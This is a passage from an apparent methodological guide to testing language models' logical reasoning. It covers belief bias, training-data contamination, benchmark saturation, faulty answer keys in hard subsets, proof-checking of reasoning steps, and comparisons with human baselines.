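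Some changes of form barely affect accuracy. When Chen and colleagues reordered the premises within JustLogic items, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 3.3 for Llama 3 8B. When accuracy drops after a change that preserves the logic, the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes the drop to a lack of robustness or to overfitting to public datasets. The LogiQAte examples show why a tester should first rule out a faulty rewrite.

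### Belief bias in people

The third test keeps the form of an argument and changes its subject. People often judge whether an argument is valid by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. To measure it, they combine valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In a well-known study from 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard counted how often people accepted each kind of argument. The examples here are simpler than theirs:

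| Argument | Valid? | Conclusion | Accepted in 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds lay eggs. Penguins are birds. So penguins lay eggs. | Yes | Believable | 89% |
| All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. | Yes | Unbelievable | 56% |
| All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. So penguins are birds. | No | Believable | 71% |
| All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. So crocodiles are birds. | No | Unbelievable | 10% |

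Logic and belief agree in the first and last rows, where people judged correctly 89% and 90% of the time, an average of 89.5%. They conflict in the two middle rows, where people were right 56% and 29% of the time, an average of 42.5%. The content effect is the difference between these two averages, 47 percentage points.

A test needs all four kinds of argument. If it contained only valid ones, a model that rejected unbelievable conclusions would look the same as one that found the sentences confusing. On invalid arguments, the first model would do better when the conclusion was unbelievable, because rejecting it would be correct. The confused model would probably do worse on unbelievable conclusions whether the argument was valid or invalid.

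### Belief bias in models

Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested large language models on similar problems in 2022 and found a pattern like the human one, with higher accuracy where belief and logic agreed. In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a task on separating content from form. Competing systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how plausible they sounded, and the organisers considered both accuracy and the size of the content effect. Neither measure is enough alone, because a program that guesses at random has no content effect, and a model could score 90% overall while making nearly all its mistakes where belief and logic conflict.

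Chung and colleagues built DivLogicEval by replacing the letters in logical formulas with everyday sentences that have no natural connection, so that common sense would be of little use. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.2% on these four-option questions and 39.1% when it saw the same problems as formulas with letters. With three solved examples, the gap widened to 27.2% against 38.1%. Among the models, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 51.3%, but it was tested on only 40 questions. Four graduate students who had shown they could solve the symbolic versions averaged 86.7% on a sample of 60 questions.

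The students' result suggests that the English is readable for people who know the logic. But the gap of about seven points between English and letters doesn't measure belief bias, because the benchmark has no matching set with believable content. The English version also requires more reading. When a letter occurs twice in a formula, Chung and colleagues often express it with two different sentences from natural language inference datasets. The solver has to recognise that the sentences have the same or opposite meanings, which may sometimes be debatable because those datasets use a looser standard.

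Chung and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval but rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. They infer that the two exam-based benchmarks depend less on logic than DivLogicEval does. This is weaker evidence than ReClor's options-only scores, because the changes are small and it is unclear how far such an instruction stops a model from reasoning.

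An unbelievable premise can also change the task. If a prompt asks whether "penguins can fly" is *correct*, a model that answers "no" may be stating a fact about penguins rather than judging the argument. The prompt should tell the model to accept the premises and judge only whether the conclusion follows.

A version with invented words, such as "All wugs are daxes", gives a neutral baseline. If a model does equally well with invented words and believable content but worse with unbelievable content, belief is probably causing the drop. If it does equally badly with invented words and unbelievable content, the cause could be unfamiliar wording. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven altered versions of LogicBench that include distracting text and false statements. A tester could use scores on text with only distractions to measure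 how much accuracy a model loses to harder reading, then compare that loss with the one caused by false statements.

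## Checking for leaked questions and keeping the test hard

A model can also get a question right because the question was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. This doesn't depend on clues in the question, so writing questions carefully doesn't prevent it. A high score may mean that the questions leaked or that the test has become too easy for the models.

### How questions reach the training data

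Examination questions are especially likely to leak into training data, because people post exam papers and worked solutions online. A developer who collects text from the web can accidentally pick up a question, its answer and an explanation.

Models can also be exposed to a benchmark through its own files. LogiQA includes thousands of training questions, and *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning on LogiQA as common practice for teaching models basic reasoning. This is a legitimate use of a training set, but it gives a general model the same advantage as a fine-tuned baseline.

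That advantage can be large even if no test question leaks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles whose clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the puzzles used in training and by 6.5 points on the other half. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, but the comparison test for ZebraLogic was about science, so its result is little evidence about logic.

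### LogiQA22

One way to look for leakage is to test a model on newer questions from the same source. After ChatGPT's release, Liu and colleagues built LogiQA22 for GLoRE from the 2022 Chinese civil service exam papers, using the same format as LogiQA 2.0.

| Model | LogiQA 2.0 (English) | LogiQA22 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 48.76% | 33.22% | −15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.25% | 58.49% | −13.8 |
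| DeepSeek R1 | 76.22% | 71.63% | −4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.70% | 86.30% | +0.6 |

GPT-4's drop is nearly eight times its standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is not due to chance. Leaked LogiQA 2.0 questions could explain it, but leakage into pretraining can't be the only thing that lowers scores on LogiQA22. RoBERTa dates from 2019, before either test set existed, and its score fell even further.

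The 2022 questions may be harder. Or LogiQA 2.0's random split may have put near-copies of some questions in both the training and test sets. RoBERTa was trained on the training set, so these copies would raise its score on LogiQA 2.0 but not on the 2022 questions. They would raise GPT-4's score only if its training data also included LogiQA 2.0's training questions. The two models' scores may therefore have dropped for different reasons.

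The mix of questions also differs. LogiQA 2.0 contains some American admission questions, which GPT-4 seems to do better on, judging by its 87.20% on ReClor. Nine of the 24 questions examined earlier looked like American admission questions. If the test set had the same share, and GPT-4 did as well on them as on ReClor, it would have scored only about 63% on the rest. The mix alone would then account for nine of the 14 points. A sample of 24 is too small to rely on, but someone could check this estimate by sorting the test questions by source.

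RoBERTa's drop is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give the same 48.76% for RoBERTa on ConTRoL, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake. They also don't say whether LogiQA22 is in English or Chinese. On the Chinese edition of LogiQA 2.0, RoBERTa scored 35.64% and GPT-4 70.56%. If LogiQA22 is in Chinese, GPT-4 fell by 12 points while RoBERTa barely changed, which makes leakage more plausible again. Even then, RoBERTa's score had little room to fall on harder questions, because it was only about 11 points above the 25% expected by chance.

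GPT-4 scored lower on the newer LogiQA22 than on LogiQA 2.0. Liu and colleagues argue that this suggests the model had limited exposure to newer data, which reduces concern about leakage. That may be true of LogiQA22, but a lower score on unseen questions ought to increase concern that LogiQA 2.0 leaked.

QwQ-32B's steady score doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that the model's training data run to November 2024, so it may have seen both sets, or it may have seen neither and reason well enough that any extra difficulty didn't lower its score. R1's data run to July 2024, also well after the 2022 papers, but its score fell by 4.6 points. This slightly favours the explanation that the newer questions are harder, though LogiQA 2.0 could still have leaked more widely than the newer set.

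### A comparison that separates leakage from difficulty

A tester could separate the effect of leakage from that of difficulty by giving civil service exam papers from several years, with near-duplicates removed, to models whose training data end at different dates. If leakage raises scores, a model whose data end in 2021 should do worse from the 2022 papers onwards, and one whose data end in 2023 should do worse only from 2024. If the 2022 papers are harder, both models should do worse on those papers and recover on later ones.

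*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* makes a simpler version of this comparison. It tests eight reasoning models on the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after all their cutoff dates, and on 1,037 questions from ten older tests that they could have seen. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the new test and 98.8% on the old ones, and QwQ-32B scored 92.2% and 93.2%. Kimi K2 Thinking had the largest gap of the six big models, but it scored higher on the new test (100%) than on the old ones (97.2%), which is the opposite of what leakage would produce.

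The new test has only 77 questions, so it could miss small effects. The standard error of QwQ-32B's one-point difference is about 3.2 points, which means memory could still have added as much as seven points to its score on the older tests. But GPT-5 missed just one question on a test that it can't have seen, so leakage isn't needed to explain high scores on LSAT questions, including those in ReClor. The result doesn't apply directly to LogiQA, whose questions come from a different examination.

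### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can't repeat this search on a closed model, but Olmo 3's developers publish its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed the error.

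Text matching misses leaked questions that have been reworded. For two programming benchmarks, Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to find training items that taught the solution to a test question in different words. They then ran standard filters on these items. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

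Translation causes the same problem for LogiQA. The English and Chinese versions of a question share almost no text, so a search for the English version would miss the original exam paper and any tutor's explanation of it in Chinese.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that matches similar words as well as identical ones. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this softer search flagged, and manual checks confirmed contamination in several, including one about direct and alternating current. A leaked logic question rewritten with new names and a new setting would probably still go undetected, because too many of its words would have changed even though the reasoning was the same.

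### Testing the model's memory

When the training data aren't public, a tester can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the rest word for word. For the choir item, the prompt might stop after "Ana is a member of the choir". If the model continued with the facts about Ben and Cleo and then all four options in order, it has almost certainly seen the item before.

Failing to complete the text proves much less. A model can remember that Ben is not a member without remembering how the question was worded, and an instruction-tuned model may try to solve half a question instead of continuing it. Spiesberger and colleagues add that such tests usually match strings, so they are unlikely to detect reworded copies. A model may also complete a question it has never seen, because template sentences are easy to predict. Running the same test on newly written items in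 the same style would show how often this happens.

Another way to check for leaked questions is to test models on altered copies. Before building their LogiHard benchmark, Liu and colleagues shuffled the options of 6,235 exam questions, apparently those of LogiEval, and separately replaced each correct option with "None of the above". They report that twelve models lost less than 1.8 points from shuffling and less than 2.5 from the replacement. In contrast, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, report strong effects from a similar replacement across 16 models.

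The LogiHard figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Ten of the twelve scores on the original questions are multiples of half a percentage point, which is very unlikely with 6,235 questions unless somebody rounded the scores or used a smaller sample. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 79.06% is also identical to the score that the LogiEval paper reports for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shuffling the options can't detect a model that remembers the text of the right one, because the model can recognise that text in any position. It is better to change the question so that the answer changes. Suppose a tester swaps Ben and Cleo in the premises of the choir item and changes option A to "Cleo is not a member of the choir". The answer is now A, but a model that relies on memory will still choose B. *HardcoreLogic* does something similar with over 5,000 puzzles from ten games, using unusual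 variants because models may have memorised the standard forms. A low score on an unusual variant may also mean that its rules are harder, so the tester needs variants of known difficulty.

### Private, fresh and generated questions

Builders can limit leaks by restricting access to a test's questions or answers. Yu and colleagues did not publish the answers to ReClor's test questions, so GLoRE uses the 500 validation questions, whose answers are public. Requests for the LogiEval dataset are each reviewed by hand, but its questions came from public practice materials, so the review restricts access only to the file and not to the questions themselves.

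Newly written questions are easier to keep secret. LLMEval, a project of Fudan University's language-processing lab, withholds 20% of its logic benchmark (50 ordinary and 36 hard items). A model that does much better on the public part than on the withheld part has probably seen some of the public questions. With 50 items, though, a score of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the comparison would detect only a large leak. Testing a closed model also requires sending the private questions to the company that runs it.

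Questions from a new exam paper won't be in a model's training data if those data end before the paper's release. But they soon get into the training data of newer models, and few new papers are published. The Law School Admission Council publishes one used LSAT a year, with about 77 questions, and differences in difficulty make it hard to compare scores from one year to the next.

A generator can replace leaked questions, but a model may still have trained on similar ones. Olmo 3, for example, trained on half of ZebraLogic's generated puzzles.

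### How close recent models are to the maximum

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Nobody seems to have published LogiQA or ReClor scores for a model released in 2026, so the newest figures for those two tests are for older models. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports the AR-LSAT figure, and *HyperLogic* reports those for FOLIO and ZebraLogic.

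| Test set | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | OpenAI o1 (2024) | 90.0% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | QwQ-32B (2025) | 85.7% |
| ReClor, validation set | QwQ-32B (2025) | 93.8% |
| AR-LSAT | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 95.7% |
| FOLIO, 200 items | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 86.0% |
| ZebraLogic, 200 items | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 100% |

Logic-grid puzzles no longer separate strong models. GLM-5.3 scored 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 98.5% on the same ZebraLogic puzzles. On AR-LSAT, Kimi K2.5 missed ten of 230 questions. FOLIO looks less saturated, but even a perfect reasoner would score only about 92% because some of its labels are wrong.

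Models have improved very quickly on some newer tests. DivLogicEval uses sentences with no natural connection to one another. On this test, o1-preview led with 51.3% on a small sample, while the three 2026 models in *HyperLogic* scored between 77.5% and 80.5%.

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Draft-and-Prune* reports that DeepSeek R1 scored 83.0% on AR-LSAT with three solved examples in the prompt, while GLoRE reports 90.0% on the same questions with no examples. That seven-point gap is larger than most differences between current models.

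### LogiEval-Hard

When a test saturates, a quick way to make it harder is to keep only the questions that some model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues created LogiEval-Hard this way. They had a small model attempt each LogiEval question three times and kept the 1,617 questions it got wrong at least twice, about 26% of the total.

The paper's introduction names QwQ-32B as the model used for this job, but its abstract and method description name Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the team ran on its own server. Qwen3-30B-A3B also seems more likely because QwQ-32B missed too few questions. QwQ-32B scored 80.3% on LogiEval, so it missed about 1,226 questions, fewer than the 1,617 in LogiEval-Hard. It missed about 89 of the artificial-language questions, but LogiEval-Hard contains 120 such questions.

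The best-known result for LogiEval-Hard, an accuracy of 37.97%, is the score of a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which got 80.8% on the full benchmark. The paper's introduction describes the 37.97% as an average over all models, but the table with this figure covers only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and that model's scores for the different reasoning types combine to 37.97%.

Random guessing would score about 30% on LogiEval-Hard, because most of its questions have three options. Gemini scored 28% on the 982 textual entailment questions, the largest group, and 16% on syllogisms. If the entailment questions have three options, guessing would score about 33% on them, which is higher than Gemini's score.

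Very hard logic wouldn't normally push a model's score below chance. The team chose questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B got wrong, so Gemini may have made the same mistakes. It may also have given correct answers that didn't match the key.

### How selecting failures collects wrong keys

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong therefore also keeps questions with faulty keys, and these can make up a much larger share of the hard subset than of the original test.

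Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the screening model scores 80%. Of every 100 questions, the filter keeps the 20 that the model apparently missed. If the model never happens to choose the wrong answer in the key, all five faulty questions are among them:

0.05 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

A quarter of the hard subset is then faulty. A perfect reasoner would score 95% on the full test but only 75% on the subset. If the screening model's answer matched the key on one of the five faulty questions, the filter would keep the other four, and the faulty share would be 20%.

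The problem gets worse as the screening model improves. If 5% of the keys were again wrong, a model that scored 90% would leave a subset in which up to half the questions had wrong keys. LogiEval's error rate is unknown, but if it were 5%, up to 19% of the questions in LogiEval-Hard could have wrong keys.

Running the screening model three times removes questions that the model missed through bad luck, but not questions with a wrong answer key, because a correct answer to those is marked as a failure every time.

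Questions that every model misses are the most suspicious. Liu and colleagues report that all seven of their models missed the same 18.3% of LogiEval's questions, but their own results show that the share can't be higher than 14.5%. In each task format, the questions that every model missed can't outnumber those the best model missed, and adding up these limits gives 14.5%. That could still be about 900 questions, and a person should read them before anyone treats them as evidence of what models can't do.

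A builder who wants a harder subset should check every question the filter keeps. If that takes too long, checking 100 questions from the subset and 100 from the rest would at least show how much the filter has concentrated the errors.

### Making questions harder without selecting failures

Liu and colleagues instead chose LogiHard's questions using the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote for each one. They scored this reasoning on nine features, such as how often it changed direction with words like "Wait" or "However", and kept the 2,000 highest-scoring questions. The method doesn't use the answer key, but an ambiguous question could make a model's reasoning change direction just as often as a difficult one, so these questions need checking too.

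They then rewrote 539 of the questions so that the new options are claims about which of the original options are correct. In the choir item, the four original options would become statements I to IV, and the new options might include "Only II is correct", "I or II is correct" and "III is correct". The model has to select every true option, which here means the first two, because II is the only correct statement. On a hard subset of these questions, the twelve models scored between 5% and 38%.

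Much of the difficulty comes from the format. In 58.3% of the responses, the model stopped after finding one or two right options. A model that remembers that Ben is not a member can still work out which combinations are true without reading the premises, so the change does not make memorised answers useless, as Liu and colleagues claim it does. The question also has to be reworded as one about which statements *follow*, because the method treats every wrong option as false, and whether "Cleo is a member of the choir" is true is unknown.

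The *HyperLogic* team instead had AI agents rewrite student-written questions, adding more cases to consider, irrelevant premises and extra sub-questions. The team did not select questions based on whether a model failed them, so this process doesn't collect wrong answer keys the way LogiEval-Hard's does. Seven models scored 83.9–89.8% on the students' questions and 44.6–77.6% on the rewritten ones.

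Part of this drop comes from the all-correct scoring, since rewritten items average 4.7 sub-questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the sub-questions correctly but only 77.6% of the items. GLM-5.3, which scored 45.6%, ran out of space before giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts. Excluding those attempts would raise its score to about 55%.

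## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the answer

Choosing the right option is weak evidence of a valid derivation, even when the question is new and the answer key is correct, because a random guess among four options succeeds one time in four. A model that solves 60% of four-option items and guesses the rest will score about 70%, and one in seven of its right answers will be a guess.

Two errors can also cancel out, as in this invalid argument for the right option in the choir example, that Ben is not a member:

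1. Every member of the choir can read music, so everyone who can read music is a member.
2. Ben cannot read music.
3. So Ben is not a member.

Step 1 reverses the premise. Step 3 then denies the antecedent, since the reversed premise doesn't rule out members who can't read music. The two mistakes lead to the correct conclusion, which modus tollens gives in one step from the original premise. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that Cleo is a member, but a tester who marks only answers won't notice the mistakes unless the test also asks about Cleo.

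### Comparing a model's proof with a reference

The oldest way to mark steps is to compare them with a stored proof. ProofWriter stores over 3,000 proofs for some questions, and Tafjord and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match with one of a question's stored proofs, so a proof with a single unneeded rule got no credit. On questions of depth five, their model got 99.3% of the answers right but only 86.4% of the proofs. A version trained only up to depth three got 93.7% of the answers and 35.1% of the proofs on open-world questions of depth five, so most of its right answers came without an acceptable proof.

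Nobody can list every proof for a question written in everyday English. In *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024), six people who had studied logic wrote 1,430 proofs for FOLIO's items. Each step gives a conclusion, an inference rule, and the one or two premises or earlier steps it uses. Each item has only one proof because proofs of up to five steps took about five minutes on average to write, and longer ones took about an hour.

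A model may find a valid proof that differs from the human one. To allow for this, the team sampled several proofs per item and counted a success if GPT-4 judged that any of them followed the human proof. GPT-4's own proofs matched 55.3% of the time with one attempt and 66.9% with twenty. Matching the human proof is still a poor measure of validity, because the annotators could not use proof by contradiction or proof by cases, and a model that tends to use those methods will rarely match them.

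The team also read GPT-4's proofs. Of its correct answers, 10.7% had faulty reasoning, so its score falls from 65.2% when only the answer counts to 58.2% when the proof must also be sound. In 70% of the wrong answers, GPT-4 never found the chain of steps. Only 10% had a wrong derivation at a particular step. Checking steps one at a time would therefore miss most of these failures.

One of the printed failures may be a correct answer. For the conclusion that Kate has not taken a selfie at the Sagrada Família, the recorded answer is "true" and GPT-4 answered "uncertain". Under the printed premises, everyone who has taken such a selfie has visited Madrid, and Kate could have taken one, left the United States and never visited Barcelona. GPT-4 is right unless "Madrid" is a misprint or the reader adds that the church is in Barcelona.

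### Translating each step for a theorem prover

A theorem prover can check steps without a reference proof. In December 2025, Zheng and colleagues presented a system of this kind called MATP. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and all the written steps into first-order logic together, which helps to keep the names consistent. The prover Vampire then labels each step true, false or unknown, given the premises. Finally, a program takes the true steps alone and tests whether they prove the recorded answer. Right answers fall into four categories:

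| Category | Every step true? | Do the true steps prove the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes |
| T2 | No | Yes |
| T3 | Yes | No |
| T4 | No | No |

Two more categories divide the wrong answers by whether they contain a bad step.

Zheng and colleagues applied this to 10,830 responses from five general models and five reasoning models. Each model answered 384 items from ProntoQA-OOD (a version of ProntoQA with more inference rules), 344 from ProofWriter and 355 from FOLIO. On ProntoQA-OOD the two groups of models had similar accuracy, but the reasoning models wrote more coherent arguments. Over 96% of DeepSeek R1's responses were in category T1, while Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a valid proof in its steps. Zheng and colleagues chart the share of flawed responses by model and data set but give no overall rate.

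Similar accuracy is unsurprising here because every ProntoQA-OOD conclusion in the sample is true. Little besides the reasoning steps could distinguish good reasoners from bad ones.

MATP is lenient because it checks each step against the premises, not against the reasons the model gave. In the invalid argument about Ben, "everyone who can read music is a member" is unknown, but "Ben is not a member" is true and proves the answer by itself. The argument would therefore be classed as T2, among the responses that contain a valid proof. By the same rule, a response whose only step was the right conclusion would be classed as T1.

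Translation is the other weakness. MATP failed to analyse 1.04% of responses on ProntoQA-OOD, 1.22% on ProofWriter and 31.92% on FOLIO. On FOLIO, about 4% of the translations did not run, and another 28% ran but gave an answer that differed from the answer key, sometimes because of an error in FOLIO. The team excluded the failed cases, so its FOLIO results probably describe the items with simpler language.

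Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use a stricter test. Each step has to follow from the premises and earlier conclusions that the model cites for it, plus any background assumption it states. The argument about Ben would fail at step 3. These are their results for GPT-5-nano before any correction:

| Data set | Right answers | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 100% | 11.2% |
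| ProofWriter | 100% | 24.6% |
| FOLIO | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| LogiQA | 50.9% | 54.8% |

An unverified step may still be valid. The solver may be unable to decide it, or the translation may be faulty, and both are more likely with examination prose. Hu and colleagues also had models rewrite the steps that failed. For Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, this cut the unverified share from 75.6% to 27.8%, but accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. If most of those steps had been mistakes, correcting them should have raised accuracy. The LogiQA figure therefore doesn't measure the share of invalid reasoning.

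### Asking another model to judge the steps

A language model can judge a reasoning step in ordinary English, so the step doesn't have to be translated into a formal language. *SymStep* (2026) objects to an earlier method of this kind, arguing that the judge's own errors and biases go undetected.

Zheng and colleagues compared MATP with two such judges on 600 hand-labelled responses. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the labels true, false and unknown.

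| Data set | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

These figures understate how well the judges did. Macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, so a judge that was right about nearly every true step but missed the few bad ones could score about 33%. On a separate task, sorting 200 purpose-built arguments into the categories T1 to T4, MATP got 99% right, R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. R1 and GPT-4o are also old models now.

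The judges often rejected correct steps that left something implicit or combined several inferences. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a prompt that should help. The judge receives the premises, the named rule and the claim for one step, and decides only whether the claim follows. A tester could use a prover where the translation is reliable and a judge with this prompt for the rest, and have a person check a sample of the results from both.

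### Errors in the human-written proofs

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, October 2026) used the solver Z3 to check the human-written proofs in P-FOLIO. A model translated each step's conclusion into logic, and Z3 tested whether it followed from the premises or earlier steps that the annotator had cited. Many items had unusable formulas, so the check covered 386 of the 871 proofs.

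| Result | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the cited support | 1,075 | 82.4% |
| Follows only from the full set of premises | 191 | 14.6% |
| Does not follow even from the full set | 39 | 3.0% |
| Total checked | 1,305 | 100% |

Most of the failures are poor citations. One proof concludes that a German politician belonged to two parliaments, but it cites only the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships and omits the premise that he was a German politician. Of the 39 steps in the third row, Ansari and Liza attribute 21 to human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to FOLIO's formulas. In one of the human errors, the annotator concluded that a Harry Styles song is neither classical music that Max listens to nor from the 12th century, when the premise was only that it is not both.

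Confirmed reasoning errors therefore affect 1.6% of the checked steps. The true rate could be higher, because the 191 steps in the second row may include some like the argument about Ben, which has a true conclusion but a bad reason for it.

Whole proofs passed less often than individual steps, since one bad step fails the whole proof. Of the 386 proofs, 202 (52.3%) passed. A proof also failed if a step had no usable translation or cited a step missing from the file, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well people reason. The sample proof printed in the P-FOLIO paper, for example, cites a step D10 that isn't there.

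Given the audit's results, a model should not automatically lose marks when its proof differs from the reference proof. A model that cited both premises about Schmidt would be right, even though its proof would not match the reference. It is safer to compare only the intermediate conclusions, ignore the citations, and have a prover or a person check every disagreement. The 202 proofs that passed are a good place to start, though four translations in a sample of 50 passed steps did not match the English.

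### When writing out the steps helps

Step-level scoring requires the model to write steps, which can change its answer. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied this effect in *Boule or Baguette?*. They built PITA, a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof or a failed proof search in the language Lean. They trained some models to write the proof and then answer "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

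| Set | Problems | Direct answer | Proof first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Varied, few steps | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Imply ("if … then" only) | Varied, few steps | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Or (is a statement in a list?) | Little variety, more steps | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole | Little variety, many steps | 83.4% | 36.6% |

Compared with answering directly, writing a proof helped models on varied problems with short proofs but hurt them on problems that resembled one another and had long proofs. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the Kempner Institute's summary for general readers, reports an advantage of up to 50 percentage points for direct answers.

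The sizes of these gaps can be misleading. In the Imply set, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were. When true and false statements count equally, the 42-point gap shrinks to between 7 and 11 points. On the pigeonhole problems, 49% of the attempts with a proof never reached an answer, so much of that loss came from failing to finish.

Tong and colleagues also replayed some of the written proofs in Lean, using a smaller model and 100 statements from each set. Among statements with the right final label, the steps were also correct for 84% in Full, 91% in Or, 63% in Pigeonhole and 39% in Imply, so most right answers in Imply followed a faulty derivation.

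The study gives testers a reason to run long items both with and without reasoning steps, but it does not show that current reasoning models should skip the steps. The study's models copied the style of the formal proofs they were given, whereas reasoning models develop their own approach during reinforcement learning and write in ordinary language.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

A model may write a valid derivation that does not show how it reached its answer. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) cites analyses in which models gave correct answers, but the steps they wrote did not reflect the underlying process. A model might recognise the answer first and then write a justification to fit.

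In 2020, Tafjord and colleagues asked their model about each step of its own proofs as a separate question. The version trained only up to depth three got 35.1% of the proofs at depth five right, but it confirmed every step in only 16.4%. They also built a version that infers one fact at a time and adds it to the premises, so the answer must depend on the steps. It got 86.4% of the same proofs right. This method guarantees the order of the steps but doesn't control how the model arrives at each one.

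With an ordinary model, a tester can replace one written step with a false one and let the model continue. If the answer never changes, it probably did not depend on that step.

The objection matters most for claims about a model's inner workings. A reader who wants to know whether a conclusion follows can check the derivation, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. All 52 complete proofs that Lean accepted in the Kempner test had the right label, as they must if the checker is sound. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses the same kind of check in training, rewarding a model for steps that a prover accepts.

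Valid derivations are also better evidence of ability than correct answers, because guessing will almost never produce five valid steps from the premises to the conclusion. If a model regularly writes such derivations for new questions, it can construct deductive arguments, even if it sometimes chooses the answer before writing the steps.

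## Comparing scores with human results and with other tests

Benchmark papers often report a human score beside the models' scores and describe a model as above or below human level. The meaning of "human level" depends on who answered the questions, how many they answered and how the researchers combined the results.

### Where the human scores come from

| Benchmark | Who answered | Questions | What "above human level" means |
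|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Three postgraduates | 500 | Above 86%, the average of three students |
| ReClor | Ten graduate students | 10 each | Above 63%, the average of ten short tests |
| LogiQA22, in GLoRE | Five co-authors | 150 | Above the accuracy of people who worked on the benchmark |
| JustLogic | 18 online workers | 7 each | Above 73%, the average of paid volunteers |
| LogiEval | Past examination candidates | Not given | Above a past passing rate |

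For LogiQA, Liu and colleagues also give a "ceiling" of 95%, which counts a question as solved if any of the three students got it right. Despite its name, this is not a limit on how well a person can do. It depends heavily on the number of people. If each of *n* people has accuracy *p* and their mistakes are independent, the ceiling is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the ceiling is the share of questions that at least one person answers correctly, three people guessing independently among four options would have a ceiling of 58%, and ten would have a ceiling of 94%. Three students who are each 86% accurate should reach 99.7% if their errors are independent.

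The students' combined answers scored only 95% because their mistakes often fell on the same 25 questions, some of which may have wrong recorded answers. On the other 475 questions, the students averaged 90.5%.

A model's score should be compared with the 86% if the model answers each question once, and with the 95% only if it gets three attempts and credit for the best one.

On ReClor, the ten students got 63 of 100 answers right, so the 95% interval for their average is about 54% to 72%. Yu and colleagues set the ceiling at 100% without measuring it, reasoning that the dataset contains no ambiguous questions.

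In the same 2020 paper, the larger version of RoBERTa scored 65.1%, two points above the students' average, after extra training on RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese school students. That lead is well within the margin of error, and it came entirely from the questions that models can often answer from the options alone. RoBERTa scored 79% on those questions, compared with 57% for the students, and 54% on the rest, compared with 67% for the students.

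GLoRE takes most of its human figures from earlier papers. Its figures for LogiQA 2.0 are 86% and 95%, the same as for the original LogiQA, so the people may have answered different questions from the models. GLoRE also calls GPT-4's 87% on ReClor "near-human", although its table gives a human average of 63%. That description makes sense only if GPT-4 is being compared with the assumed ceiling of 100%.

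For LogiQA22, the test subjects were five of GLoRE's co-authors, who knew how the test worked and may have seen some of the questions before. It is unclear whether each of them answered all 150 questions or only some.

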